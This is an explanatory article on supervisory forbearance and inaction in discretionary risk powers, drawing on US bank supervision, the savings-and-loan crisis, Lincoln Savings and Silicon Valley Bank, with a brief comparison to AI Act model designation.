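# Supervisory inaction and forbearance in the use of discretionary risk powers

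## What discretionary risk powers are and how they can fail

A discretionary risk power lets a public authority impose extra legal duties on a firm or product it judges risky, without a fixed numerical threshold deciding the matter. US bank supervisors have held such powers for decades. The European Commission has a newer one under the EU's AI Act, which lets it formally designate an AI model as belonging to a category with extra safety duties. Enforcement began in August 2026. An authority can abuse such a power by using it against a firm that poses no real danger, or it can fail to use the power while a danger grows. Which happens more often matters to anyone drafting such a law, because the usual safeguards against abuse (hearings, appeals, high standards of proof) also tend to slow action. Most of the evidence comes from banking, where the powers are old and failures have been costly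 enough to prompt official inquiries.

### Why lawmakers add judgment to numbers

The simplest way to decide which banks carry extra duties is to set a size threshold. Labonte and Perkins (2021) set out the advantages in *Over the Line*, a review of US bank rules for the Congressional Research Service. A single threshold makes clear which banks a rule covers, takes no complex analysis to apply, and may offer fewer openings for evasion than several criteria would. But size is only correlated with the things that make a bank dangerous, and a bank approaching the threshold knows exactly how much it can grow before the rule applies.

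Since 2020, stricter US rules have started at $100 billion in assets and tightened at $250 billion and $700 billion. In the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), Siedlarek and Wang compared bank sizes before and after the change. Banks bunched just below $100 billion once that threshold existed, and less clearly below $250 billion, though several still crossed. A $95 billion bank with shaky loans may be more dangerous than a $150 billion bank with sound ones, yet the larger bank faces stricter rules. Some rules therefore let regulators override a size threshold. Labonte and Perkins note, for instance, that small banks may use a simplified capital measure, but regulators can refuse it to a bank they consider too risky.

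The AI Act has a similar structure. A general-purpose model can be classified as a "model with systemic risk" if its training compute, the amount of calculation used to build it, passes a threshold. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Better data and methods may let a developer reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, and a developer who wants to avoid the duties could stop training just below the threshold. Designation lets the Commission apply those duties to a model that the threshold misses.

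An override of this sort has a weakness that a threshold largely lacks. It does nothing until an official decides to use it.

### The minimum of bank supervision

A bank lends and invests mostly borrowed money. Its capital is the value of its assets minus its debts. This is the owners' stake, and it absorbs losses first. A bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $92 million has $8 million of capital. A loss of $10 million would make it insolvent, meaning that its debts would exceed its assets.

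In the United States, the Deposit Insurance Fund, which is funded by levies on banks, protects depositors of a failed bank up to $250,000 each per type of account. Insured depositors therefore have little reason to monitor their bank or withdraw their money when it is in trouble. Depositors with more than the limit do withdraw, as they did from Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank would rather not supply new capital, because, as *Bank Capital Forbearance* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2019) points out, it would largely benefit the bank's creditors. The task of getting the bank to fix its problems therefore falls to the supervisor, a public authority, or its staff, that examines firms and can order them to change.

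US examiners use the CAMELS system, named for its six components, to grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall grade, which is not an average of the six, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). How much the softer components should count is disputed. The banking agencies' own analysis of grades from 2000 to 2025, published in the Federal Register (2026), suggested that management had carried the most weight in the overall grade, and the agencies proposed to end its special status. On December 4, 2026, their coordinating council, the FFIEC (2026), completed a revision that ties grades more closely to material financial risk. Each agency still has to adopt it.

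When examiners find a weakness, they can respond in steps:

- A supervisory observation is a remark that binds nobody.
- A supervisory finding is a written notice that the bank must correct a weakness. US agencies call these matters requiring attention.
- Informal enforcement usually means a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank commits itself to repairs.
- Formal enforcement means a written agreement, a cease-and-desist order or a fine.
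- Closure is the last step. The authority that chartered the bank shuts it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, takes over what is left as receiver.

Escalation means moving from a milder step to a stronger one when a problem persists. GAO reports that at the Federal Reserve, an overall grade of 3 generally leads to informal enforcement and a 4 or 5 to formal enforcement. Since 1991, a separate system called prompt corrective action has required certain steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels, but supervisors use their judgment for nearly everything else.

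The legal ground for a formal order is often an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that Congress never defined. When Congress created the cease-and-desist power in 1966, a senior regulator, John Horne, described such a practice as imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" would be abnormal risk, loss or damage. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have written a narrower definition, in force since November 2, 2026. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that future harm must be likely rather than merely possible before an agency can order a bank to stop. A finding requires only that the practice "could reasonably be expected to" cause material harm.

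The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) requires "a significant probability of significant harm" before staff make a finding about a future danger. Enforcement requires an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, where abnormal means substantially higher than significant.

### Four outcomes

A supervisor can act or not, and the risk can justify action or not.

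| | The risk justifies action | The risk does not justify action |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor acts** | Timely action | Overreach |
| **The supervisor does not act** | Failure to act, usually including forbearance | Justified restraint |

The table simplifies these concepts. Overreach also includes using a power for a purpose the law does not allow, and the firm it is used against may well be risky.

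Forbearance means knowingly not applying a rule or power to a firm that meets the conditions for it. That is usually a failure, but it need not be. In Martynova and colleagues' model, a supervisor knows exactly which banks are short of capital, and can either recapitalise them with public money or leave them alone and risk their collapse. It intervenes in one bank after another until the next intervention would do as much harm as the expected damage from leaving one more bank alone, and it leaves the rest alone. The harm from intervening includes both the burden of raising public money and the political and reputational damage to the supervisor. Unlike the burden of raising public money, the damage to the supervisor is mostly not a loss to the public, so a supervisor who counts it will leave too many banks alone.

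That gap is one source of inaction bias, a systematic tendency to act less often or later than the public interest requires, given what the authority knows. Inaction bias has no cell in the table because it is a property of many decisions taken together, whereas forbearance describes a single decision.

Justified restraint deserves more credit than it tends to get after a crisis. *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision* (Schammo, 2019), a legal study of the authorities that protect the financial system as a whole, applies an argument from investment theory. Waiting can be sensible when the situation is uncertain, the action would be hard to reverse and the decision-maker can choose when to act, because acting now gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

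Schammo also gives three reasons why the argument for waiting often fails. Some of the uncertainty is about the tool itself, and supervisors can't learn how it works without using it. Waiting can be as irreversible as acting if the crisis arrives first. Supervisors can also often take a middle course by introducing a measure gradually and adjusting it along the way.

### Five things people call inaction

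Critics of a supervisor tend to use "inaction" for at least five different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

*Not detecting a risk* is a failure of information or competence. Schammo defines inaction as a conscious decision not to act, so his definition excludes such failures. More examiners or better data may help supervisors detect risks, but a duty to act on known problems will not.

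Supervisors can fail by *detecting a risk without escalating it*. GAO found this pattern at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, where examiners had recorded concerns years before both banks failed in 2023. A large number of written findings can hide the lack of escalation because it makes supervisors look active.

*Acting too weakly* means choosing a step that the supervisor has reason to think will not work, such as accepting a second promise from a management that broke the first. *Acting too late* means taking an adequate step when it can no longer help. The two are easy to confuse because a supervisor who starts with weak measures usually takes strong ones late.

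*Never using a formal power* concerns the power itself rather than any particular firm, and it is the hardest of the five to interpret. US regulators can require large banks to build up extra capital in good times, through the countercyclical capital buffer, but according to the Cleveland Fed they have never activated it. They may have been wrong not to, or conditions may never have called for it. Another example looks more suspicious. When regulators sorted large banks into categories by size and complexity, they reserved the right to change a bank's category. Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, argues that in practice they went almost entirely by size, even though risks were evident at some mid-sized banks before 2023. Failing to finish a required rule is a different problem. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Federal Reserve to set standards for early intervention at large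 bank holding companies. GAO reports that the Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it. Because the Act required the Federal Reserve to create this tool, it cannot defend the omission as a use of discretion.

### A suspicion and half the evidence

In a hypothetical case, a bank has adequate capital and an overall grade of 2, but its examiners suspect that it overvalues its property loans. The valuations are old, and new ones will take three months. The examiners think there is a one in five chance that they are right. If they are, the bank has a 5% chance of failing in any quarter, and a failure would cost $2 billion. Making the bank cut its lending and raise capital now would remove the danger but cost $60 million, whether or not they are right.

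If the supervisor waits for the valuations, the expected loss from a failure during those three months is 0.2 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or $20 million. If the suspicion proves correct and the bank has not failed, the supervisor then imposes the remedy, which adds about $11 million in expectation. Waiting is justified restraint here because its expected cost is about $31 million, compared with $60 million for acting at once.

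If the valuations do not arrive and the supervisor keeps waiting, the expected loss from failure rises over a year to about $74 million, more than the remedy would have cost, and the supervisor has learned nothing. A bank that cannot produce valuations for a year has probably also given its examiners grounds to raise their estimate. The supervisor is still doing the same thing, but its inaction now belongs in a different cell of the table, because waiting was justified by the information it was expected to bring.

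The other labels depend on what happens next. If the valuations arrive and confirm the problem, and examiners only add a note to the file, they have detected the problem but not escalated it. If they accept a promise to review the loans, they have probably acted too weakly. If they issue an order after large depositors have started to withdraw their money, they have acted late. If nobody had asked how old the valuations were, the examiners would have failed to detect the problem.

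Whether any of this counts as forbearance depends on the legal test. A one-in-five suspicion would hardly make harm "likely" under the new OCC and FDIC definition, so a formal order is probably unavailable at the start, even if the arithmetic supports one. Examiners could arguably issue a finding that requires new valuations by a fixed date, and they could certainly make an observation. A stricter test therefore reduces the number of cases that qualify as forbearance without making banks safer. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2026), opponents of the definition argued that it would inhibit examiners from identifying risks early, and some held that poor policies and procedures can be leading indicators of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience, and that examiners could still make observations or issue findings where a weakness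 met the test.

### Bias or bad luck

In the invented case, the decision to wait three months was correct, even though it carried a 1% chance that the bank would fail in the meantime. A supervisor who handled a hundred such banks the same way would see one fail on average. An inquiry into that failure would find a written suspicion, a cheap remedy and no action, which would look damning. The hindsight problem is that, once the outcome is known, the warning that came true stands out from those that did not, and the earlier probability of failure seems higher than it was. A fair inquiry would ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence the supervisor had, or could have obtained with ordinary diligence, at the time.

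By the same standard, some supervisors fail even though their banks survive. A supervisor who ignores a serious and well-documented weakness has made a bad decision, even if a fall in interest rates then rescues the bank.

A single failure is therefore weak evidence of bias, even when the file contains warnings. A record made at the time is better evidence if it shows that the supervisor's assessment met its own test for action and the supervisor did not act. One such record shows forbearance, but showing bias requires errors that lean in one direction across many comparable cases, with too many late interventions and too few premature ones. Timing can also reveal bias if it follows something unrelated to risk. Martynova and colleagues cite research finding that German authorities postponed bank interventions ahead of elections, a pattern that bad luck would not explain.

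Such comparisons are hard to make because inaction is harder to observe than action, as Schammo remarks, and supervisory ratings are confidential. The files that become public tend to be those of banks that failed. Without the files of banks that had similar warnings and recovered, nobody can work out how often waiting was the right decision.

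## Forbearance in the savings-and-loan crisis

The US savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s left more complete evidence on forbearance than most crises. Hundreds of institutions fell short of the same capital rules at about the same time, regulators let most of them stay open, and researchers later traced both those that recovered and those that failed.

Savings-and-loan associations, usually called thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated them, and a fund under its control, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), insured their deposits. Commercial banks had separate supervisors and a separate insurer, the FDIC. In 1980 FSLIC insured about 4,000 thrifts with $604 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's history, *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

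### How rising interest rates made thrifts insolvent

A thrift's mortgages paid a fixed rate for decades, but its depositors could withdraw their money at short notice. A thrift that held a $100,000 mortgage paying 8% and funded it with deposits costing 5% would earn $3,000 a year before expenses. If market rates rose and depositors demanded 11%, it would lose $3,000 a year. The mortgage would also be worth less, because investors could buy new ones that paid more. In an example from the FDIC, such a loan might sell for $80,000, while the thrift still owes its depositors $100,000.

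In October 1979 the Federal Reserve set out to reduce inflation, and interest rates rose sharply. The yield on three-month Treasury bills reached 16.3% in May 1981 (Thomson 1993, *The Cost of Buying Time*). The law capped what thrifts could pay on deposits, so savers moved their money elsewhere. Congress then let thrifts pay market rates, which helped them keep deposits but made the deposits cost more than the thrifts' mortgages earned.

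The savings-and-loan industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital, which excludes goodwill and other assets that can't be sold separately, fell from 5.3% of assets to 0.5% in two years. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by this measure. That count was too low because thrifts still carried most old mortgages at face value, which was more than they were worth.

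### How insolvent thrifts stayed open

An insolvent thrift could keep operating as long as depositors left their money in it, so it was up to regulators to close it. The Bank Board instead relaxed its minimum capital requirement, from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982. Two older concessions lowered the effective requirement further. New thrifts had 20 years to reach the minimum, and the Board set the requirement against average deposits over five years, so a fast-growing thrift needed capital for only part of its deposits. The owners of a new thrift could put in $2 million and build up $1.3 billion in assets within a year.

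The Board also changed what counted as capital. From 1981, a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and record the remainder as an asset. FSLIC gave weak thrifts promissory notes in exchange for certificates, which the thrifts counted as net worth. From late 1982, a thrift could count a rise in the value of its own premises as capital.

The rule on goodwill probably mattered most. Suppose a healthy thrift took over a failed one that had deposits of $100,000 and mortgages with a face value of $100,000 but worth only $80,000. It paid nothing and recorded the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill. It then booked the $20,000 discount on the mortgages as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. After July 1982 it could write off the goodwill over 40 years, at $500 a year. Together, the two entries added $1,500 a year to reported profit for the first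 decade. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the industry's regulatory capital.

At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts were insolvent on the tangible measure, but only 71 were insolvent under the Board's rules. Enforcement depended on those rules, so the Board had removed much of its basis for acting.

Up to this point regulators had mostly rewritten the capital rule rather than declined to apply it. Researchers count both as forbearance because both let a thrift without capital stay open. The Board moved toward the second approach in February 1987, when it kept the 3% minimum but announced that it was "unlikely to take administrative action" against thrifts that qualified for leniency, according to GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987).

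Regulators had little choice about some of this forbearance. To close an insolvent thrift, FSLIC had to pay off the depositors or pay a healthy firm to take them on, and at the end of 1982 it had reserves of $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and urged the Board to use notes and other devices that would not immediately add to the deficit. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell.

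The Board had enforcement powers similar to those of the bank supervisors but used them much less often, the FDIC notes. Until 1987 its examiners could not classify loans by likelihood of repayment or require thrifts to set money aside for losses promptly. Through 1984 the Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers. They pursued the strongest cases, compromised on terms, and usually avoided alleging unsafe and unsound practices because they had few precedents, which meant they set no new ones.

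### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

Ignoring interest, suppose a thrift has $95 million in assets and $100 million in insured deposits. If regulators close it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses $5 million. If it stays open, suppose the owners can put $20 million into a property development that has a one in four chance of returning $40 million and otherwise returns $5 million. The average return is $13.75 million, so this is a bad investment.

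The gamble is still worth making for the owners. If the project succeeds, the thrift has $115 million and they keep $15 million. If it fails, the thrift has $80 million and they have nothing, as before. The gamble is worth $3.75 million to them on average, and it raises the insurer's expected loss from $5 million to $15 million. The owners of a healthy thrift with $110 million in assets would turn down the same project, because it would cut the average value of their stake from $10 million to $7.5 million.

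Uninsured lenders would be wary of funding such a thrift, but insured depositors will fund it for a slightly better rate. Thrift assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as bank assets. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years by paying about one percentage point more than commercial banks on large deposits, and it failed in March 1984.

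Construction lending could also hide losses for years. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might owe $240,000 in interest and $40,000 in fees. The thrift would lend $1.28 million, pay itself the $280,000 out of the loan, and report income before the developer had repaid anything. Troubled thrifts also hurt sound ones. In Texas, their bidding for deposits forced even well-capitalized banks and thrifts to pay at least half a percentage point more.

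The theory that owners gamble more as they have less to lose explains less about individual institutions than these stories suggest. Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, examined the loans of banks and thrifts from 1984 to 1989. Among institutions with less than 3% capital, those closer to 3% held more high-risk property loans than those with the least capital, perhaps because they were trying to get back above that level. High-risk lending was also more common in states with more forbearance, even after allowing for each institution's own capital, which suggests that competition spread it to healthier lenders. Fraud received most of the press attention but accounted for only about 10% of the cost of closing thrifts, according to Thomson.

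### From $25 billion to $160 billion

A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing the 415 insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. GAO later put the total cost of the crisis at $160.1 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $132 billion. Curry and Shibut note in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* that other published totals ranged from less than $100 billion to $500 billion.

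Subtracting $25 billion from $160 billion does not give the cost of forbearance, because the two figures cover different institutions. The larger one includes thrifts that were solvent in 1982 and failed later, and nearly 300 thrifts received charters between 1983 and 1986 alone. The figures also combine money spent at different dates, and a dollar paid in 1990 is a smaller burden than a dollar paid in 1983, because the 1983 dollar could have earned interest for seven years.

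The lower figure is itself a rough estimate, because the commission assumed that the debts of insolvent thrifts exceeded their tangible assets by 10%. The economist Edward Kane estimated that FSLIC already faced losses of about $100 billion in 1982, and Richard Pratt, a former chairman of the Bank Board, later agreed. If Kane was right, delay added far less to the losses than the difference between the two figures, although falling interest rates would have erased some of the 1982 loss.

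Forbearance was one of several causes of the crisis. Congress had let thrifts make riskier loans and had raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Tax changes in 1981 encouraged a property boom, and the economy of the Southwest later collapsed. Some thrifts would have failed in that bust, as commercial banks in the region did, even if regulators had closed every insolvent thrift in 1983. The FDIC still concludes that the government could have avoided much of the cost by accepting its obligation to depositors early in the 1980s.

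### What the delay itself cost

Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office tried to isolate the effect of delay by comparing the cost of closing 1,130 thrifts with an estimate of what closing each would have cost when it first became insolvent. Prompt closure might have saved as much as $66 billion in 1990 dollars, or about half the actual cost. But he studied only thrifts that failed, so his estimate leaves out what a policy of prompt closure would have spent on closing thrifts that in fact recovered.

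DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, avoided this problem by selecting thrifts based on their capital at the end of 1979, before anyone knew the outcome. They started with the 996 thrifts that did not meet the capital standard then, left out the 44 that closed or merged during 1980, and followed the other 952 until July 1992. They estimated what each thrift's mortgages, other assets and debts would have been worth at 1979 market rates. Only 55 were solvent on that basis. Closing the insolvent ones promptly would have cost $8.36 billion, including legal and administrative costs.

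By July 1992, regulators had closed 361 of the 952 directly, at a cost of $49.7 billion. Discounted to 1980 at the interest rate on government debt, that cost is $20.34 billion, more than twice the cost of prompt closure. Under the assumptions least favourable to prompt closure, it would have cost $14.71 billion, about $5.6 billion less. The comparison leaves out most of the cost of thrifts that merged into others and failed later, and of those still waiting to be closed.

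This is stronger evidence than Bartholomew's, but it does not show that regulators made a foolish bet given what they knew. Interest rates rose much further after 1979, and nobody could have been certain that they would. Part of the later loss was therefore bad luck, and part came from the loans that thrifts made while they stayed open.

In *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC Mess?*, Kane and Yu (1994) asked whether waiting to close insolvent thrifts still made sense later in the decade. They estimated the market value of every insured thrift in each year from 1985 to 1989, added up the shortfalls of the insolvent ones, and compared the cost of closing them all immediately with the cost of waiting another year.

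| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Combined shortfall ($bn) | Cost of closing at once ($bn) | Cost of closing a year later ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,073 | 31.8 | 83.7 | 93.5 |
| 1986 | 1,194 | 45.5 | 108.3 | 92.6 |
| 1987 | 868 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 100.7 |
| 1988 | 705 | 50.7 | 96.2 | 67.2 |
| 1989 (September) | 676 | 43.1 | 87.4 | |

The closure costs assume that disposing of a thrift uses up 9% of its assets. The last column also includes a charge of 20% a year on the shortfall. Kane and Yu reason that an insurer that keeps an insolvent thrift open is in effect supplying its capital, and that a private investor would demand about that return for the risk. FSLIC never paid this charge, so including it is open to dispute, but waiting would still have cost more in 1985 and 1987 without it.

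Waiting a year to close insolvent thrifts looks cheaper in 1986 and 1988. Kane and Yu doubt the gain was real even then, because the totals leave out thrifts that newly became insolvent and the unwanted buildings that troubled thrifts financed. Between 1986 and 1989, 747 insolvent thrifts recovered and 864 others became insolvent. Owners received most of the gains from recovery, while FSLIC bore the losses. Kane and Yu conclude that the cost of delay rose on average but not in every year. The average time between insolvency and closure also grew, from about five months for thrifts closed in 1980 to 42 months for those closed in 1988.

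### A district that lost its supervisors

These studies measure what happened when regulators left insolvent thrifts open. Because supervisors normally pay more attention to risky firms, the studies do not show how thrifts behave without supervision. An office move provided an unusual opportunity to test that.

Thrift supervision was split between two groups. Examiners, who worked for the Bank Board in Washington, checked the books. Supervisors, who worked for regional Federal Home Loan Banks, judged the quality of loans and managers and pressed for corrections. In September 1983 the Board moved the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they had to cover almost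 500 thrifts between them. Fewer examiners left, but the district's examinations still fell by a third.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared thrifts in this district with thrifts elsewhere under the same rules. Those in the affected district made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close them. In their 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that risky property investments rose by about 7 percentage points of assets, compared with up to 5 points in their 2017 draft.

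Kandrac and Schlusche found no sign that oil prices accounted for the difference, although Texas had an oil boom and bust in these years. Similar commercial banks in the same states had other supervisors and did not show the same pattern. The extra risk-taking also stopped about two years later, when examiners and supervisors arrived from other regions, an effort that Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* describes as a supervision blitz.

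The experiment shows that routine supervision restrained thrifts that had insured deposits and little capital. However, it involved a loss of staff, so it provides no direct evidence about supervisors who see a problem and decide not to act.

### Lincoln Savings

At Lincoln Savings, in Irvine, California, regulators saw the problem but their superiors overruled them. Charles Keating, a property developer, bought the thrift in 1984 through a company called American Continental. Lincoln moved from home loans into land, hotels and junk bonds, and its assets grew from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion. In January 1985 the Bank Board limited direct investments of this kind to 10% of a thrift's assets unless it approved more. Examiners from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, who began work at Lincoln in 1986, found that the thrift was about $600 million over the limit and had not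 reported about $135 million in losses.

Keating had given or raised about $1.3 million for the campaigns and causes of five US senators. In April 1987 senators from this group met the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, and then the San Francisco regulators, to ask about the examination. In May the San Francisco office recommended that the government seize Lincoln. Gray's term ended weeks later. The new chairman, Danny Wall, did not follow the recommendation and took the case away from San Francisco. In May 1988 the Board signed an agreement with Lincoln that provided for a new examination run from Washington.

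The Board seized Lincoln in April 1989, a day after American Continental filed for bankruptcy and almost two years after the recommendation. The failure cost about $3 billion. More than 20,000 people, many of them elderly, had bought American Continental's uninsured bonds, often at Lincoln's branches.

Wall maintained that the evidence in 1987 had been too weak to justify a seizure. The senators' meetings took place before he became chairman, so they do not prove that political pressure decided the matter. But according to the FDIC, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress fought the Board when it tried to restrain fast-growing thrifts from 1984 onwards.

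### The case for waiting

Interest rates fell, and some thrifts recovered. GAO followed the 222 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982 under ordinary accounting rules, which are less strict than the tangible measure. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, 80 were still insolvent and 77 had closed or merged. Only 25 had capital above 3% of assets. GAO also followed 916 thrifts that had been barely solvent in 1982. Of these, 280 rose above 3%, while 186 became insolvent. Waiting worked better for thrifts that still had some capital. By the 3% test, about 31% of the barely solvent thrifts recovered fully, compared with 11% of the insolvent ones.

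GAO considered the original decision to wait "not unreasonable", because interest rates tend to move in cycles and a fall would fix the problem that a rise had caused. However, thrifts gained less from a fall in rates than they lost from a rise, because home owners could refinance their expensive mortgages when rates fell. By 1986 the argument for waiting no longer applied, because most troubled thrifts now suffered from bad loans, which GAO thought were at least as likely to get worse as to get better. By then FSLIC could hardly afford to act. In April 1987 it held less than $1 billion in cash and short-term securities and insured about $900 billion in deposits.

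The economists George Benston and Mike Carhill argued that forbearance had not cost taxpayers much. According to Kane and Yu, the argument rests on evidence that many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks. That may well be true, but a minority of reckless thrifts could still have produced most of the losses.

The experience of mutual savings banks is a better argument for limited forbearance. Like the thrifts, they held long-term mortgages and suffered when rates rose, but their insurer, the FDIC, had the money to close failing ones. It let others stay open with the help of capital certificates and restricted their growth. Some failed later, at a small fraction of what the thrifts cost. The comparison is imperfect because the FDIC dealt with far fewer institutions, and the favourable verdict comes from a history the FDIC wrote itself.

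Forbearance might also have been worth its cost to the insurance fund if it had kept credit flowing and protected local economies. Hundtofte tested this by comparing US states, measuring forbearance as the share of a state's banking assets in institutions that stayed open with less than 3% capital. Regulators might have been more lenient where they expected a recovery, which would distort a simple comparison, so Hundtofte relied on two differences that had little to do with local prospects. Some states had long offered savings-bank charters, which placed more of their institutions under the FDIC, and some regional thrift regulators were slower than others to close institutions throughout their districts.

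The effect of forbearance on economic growth during the forbearance years was unclear. One method suggested a small gain, at the edge of statistical significance, the other suggested a small loss, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero. House prices rose faster in states with more forbearance, and rates of both job creation and job destruction were higher. After forbearance ended in 1989, the effect on growth was clearly negative. A state with one standard deviation more forbearance grew about one percentage point a year more slowly, when average growth was about 3%. House prices and job creation also fell by more than they had gained.

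Hundtofte compares states with one another, so the results cannot show what closing hundreds of thrifts in 1982 would have done to the whole country. Some of the later damage may also have come from the abrupt end of forbearance, when Congress restored strict rules for institutions that had spent seven years without them.

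## Silicon Valley Bank: problems seen but not escalated

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for much the same reason as many thrifts had forty years earlier. It held long-term, fixed-rate assets, and interest rates rose. Insolvent thrifts had stayed open for years because insured depositors left their money in, but about 94% of this bank's deposits were uninsured, and depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days. Supervisors of such a bank cannot wait nearly as long. The case is unusually well documented because seven weeks after the failure the Federal Reserve published a detailed account of its own supervision, including grades and findings that normally stay confidential.

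### How the bank became vulnerable

Silicon Valley Bank, based in Santa Clara, California, served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. When investors put large sums into start-ups, the start-ups deposited much of the money there. The bank's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

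Managers put much of the new money into long-term Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. They classified most of these as "held to maturity", which lets a bank carry a security at cost even when its market price falls. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. Over that year the unrealized loss on the held-to-maturity securities grew from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, nearly as much as the bank's entire capital of $15.5 billion. None of this loss counted against its regulatory capital, so the capital triggers of prompt corrective action never applied. If enough depositors withdrew their money, the bank would have to sell the securities and take the loss.

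California's banking department and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervises banks on behalf of the Board of Governors in Washington, examined Silicon Valley Bank together. The Federal Reserve assigns banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets to a regional program and most larger ones to a more intensive program. The threshold between the two was $50 billion until July 2018, when the Board raised it after Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks. The higher threshold kept Silicon Valley Bank in the regional program for at least three more years.

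### Satisfactory grades, 2019 to 2021

Examiners gave the bank the same CAMELS grades (1 is best) three times in a row.

| Report issued | Capital | Assets | Management | Earnings | Liquidity | Market risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| August 2022 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

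In March 2019 examiners already knew that the bank depended on venture capital and private equity money, which moved in large and irregular amounts, and that managers had not formally addressed the risk. They issued a finding about this but still gave liquidity the best possible grade, because the bank had plenty of cash and could borrow cheaply. The Federal Reserve OIG considers this a missed chance to lower the grade.

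By April 2020 examiners had noted that the bank's risk-management staff lacked the authority, tools and resources to do their job. They also described its deposits as generally well diversified, which is hard to reconcile with their report of a year earlier. After the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve paused on-site work at regional banks and judged this one low-risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants. It cancelled five planned examinations in a year when the bank's assets passed $100 billion. Examiners spent 6,872 hours on the bank in 2020, down from 7,919 in 2019. A planning formula designed for small banks had recommended 50 hours a year for reviewing liquidity.

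Examiners came close to taking enforcement action in February 2021. An examination of the bank's computer systems had gone badly, and they issued three "matters requiring immediate attention", the Federal Reserve's term for urgent findings. The lead examiner told the bank that an enforcement action would follow. Staff planned a memorandum of understanding and considered lowering the management grade to 3. They then learned that the Board's lawyers would have to review the memorandum because of the bank's size. Staff neither issued the memorandum nor lowered the grade, and the two official accounts explain this differently. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, staff dropped the matter because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, staff discussed the matter with California officials, and the outcome was to monitor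 the bank's progress instead. Both accounts could be true, but the motive given in the first rests on what staff recalled after the bank failed.

The May 2021 report warned that growth was outpacing risk management, and examiners described managers as reactive. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* points out that examiners could have rated management a 3 under the written definitions. They kept the rating at 2 because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused harm.

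Interest-rate risk received even less attention. The bank had broken its own long-term limits on and off since 2017. Examiners noted deficiencies in each annual examination from 2020 to 2022, but until November 2022 they presented these only as advice, which the bank was free to ignore.

### A new team postpones a downgrade

The bank's assets exceeded $100 billion in December 2020, but the stricter rules for large banks depended on a four-quarter average, which passed that level in June 2021. (The Federal Reserve's review puts the bank's move to the large-bank program in February.) Nobody had prepared a plan for the move. In interviews, staff recalled that policymakers and senior officials in Washington did not want them to apply large-bank standards early. The San Francisco office asked for 12 more people in March 2021 and received approval in two stages, in May and June. The new team was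 not complete until August 2022, by which time the bank's assets had grown to $211 billion, from about $161 billion at the time of the move in June 2021.

The new team began by examining the bank's liquidity in August 2021, with specialists from elsewhere in the Federal Reserve. They found basic faults in the bank's stress tests and its plan for raising emergency cash. On November 2 they issued six findings, two of them urgent. Six months earlier, the previous team had given the bank's liquidity a 1, the best rating. That team could have found the same faults, because the bank fell short of guidance that applied to banks of every size.

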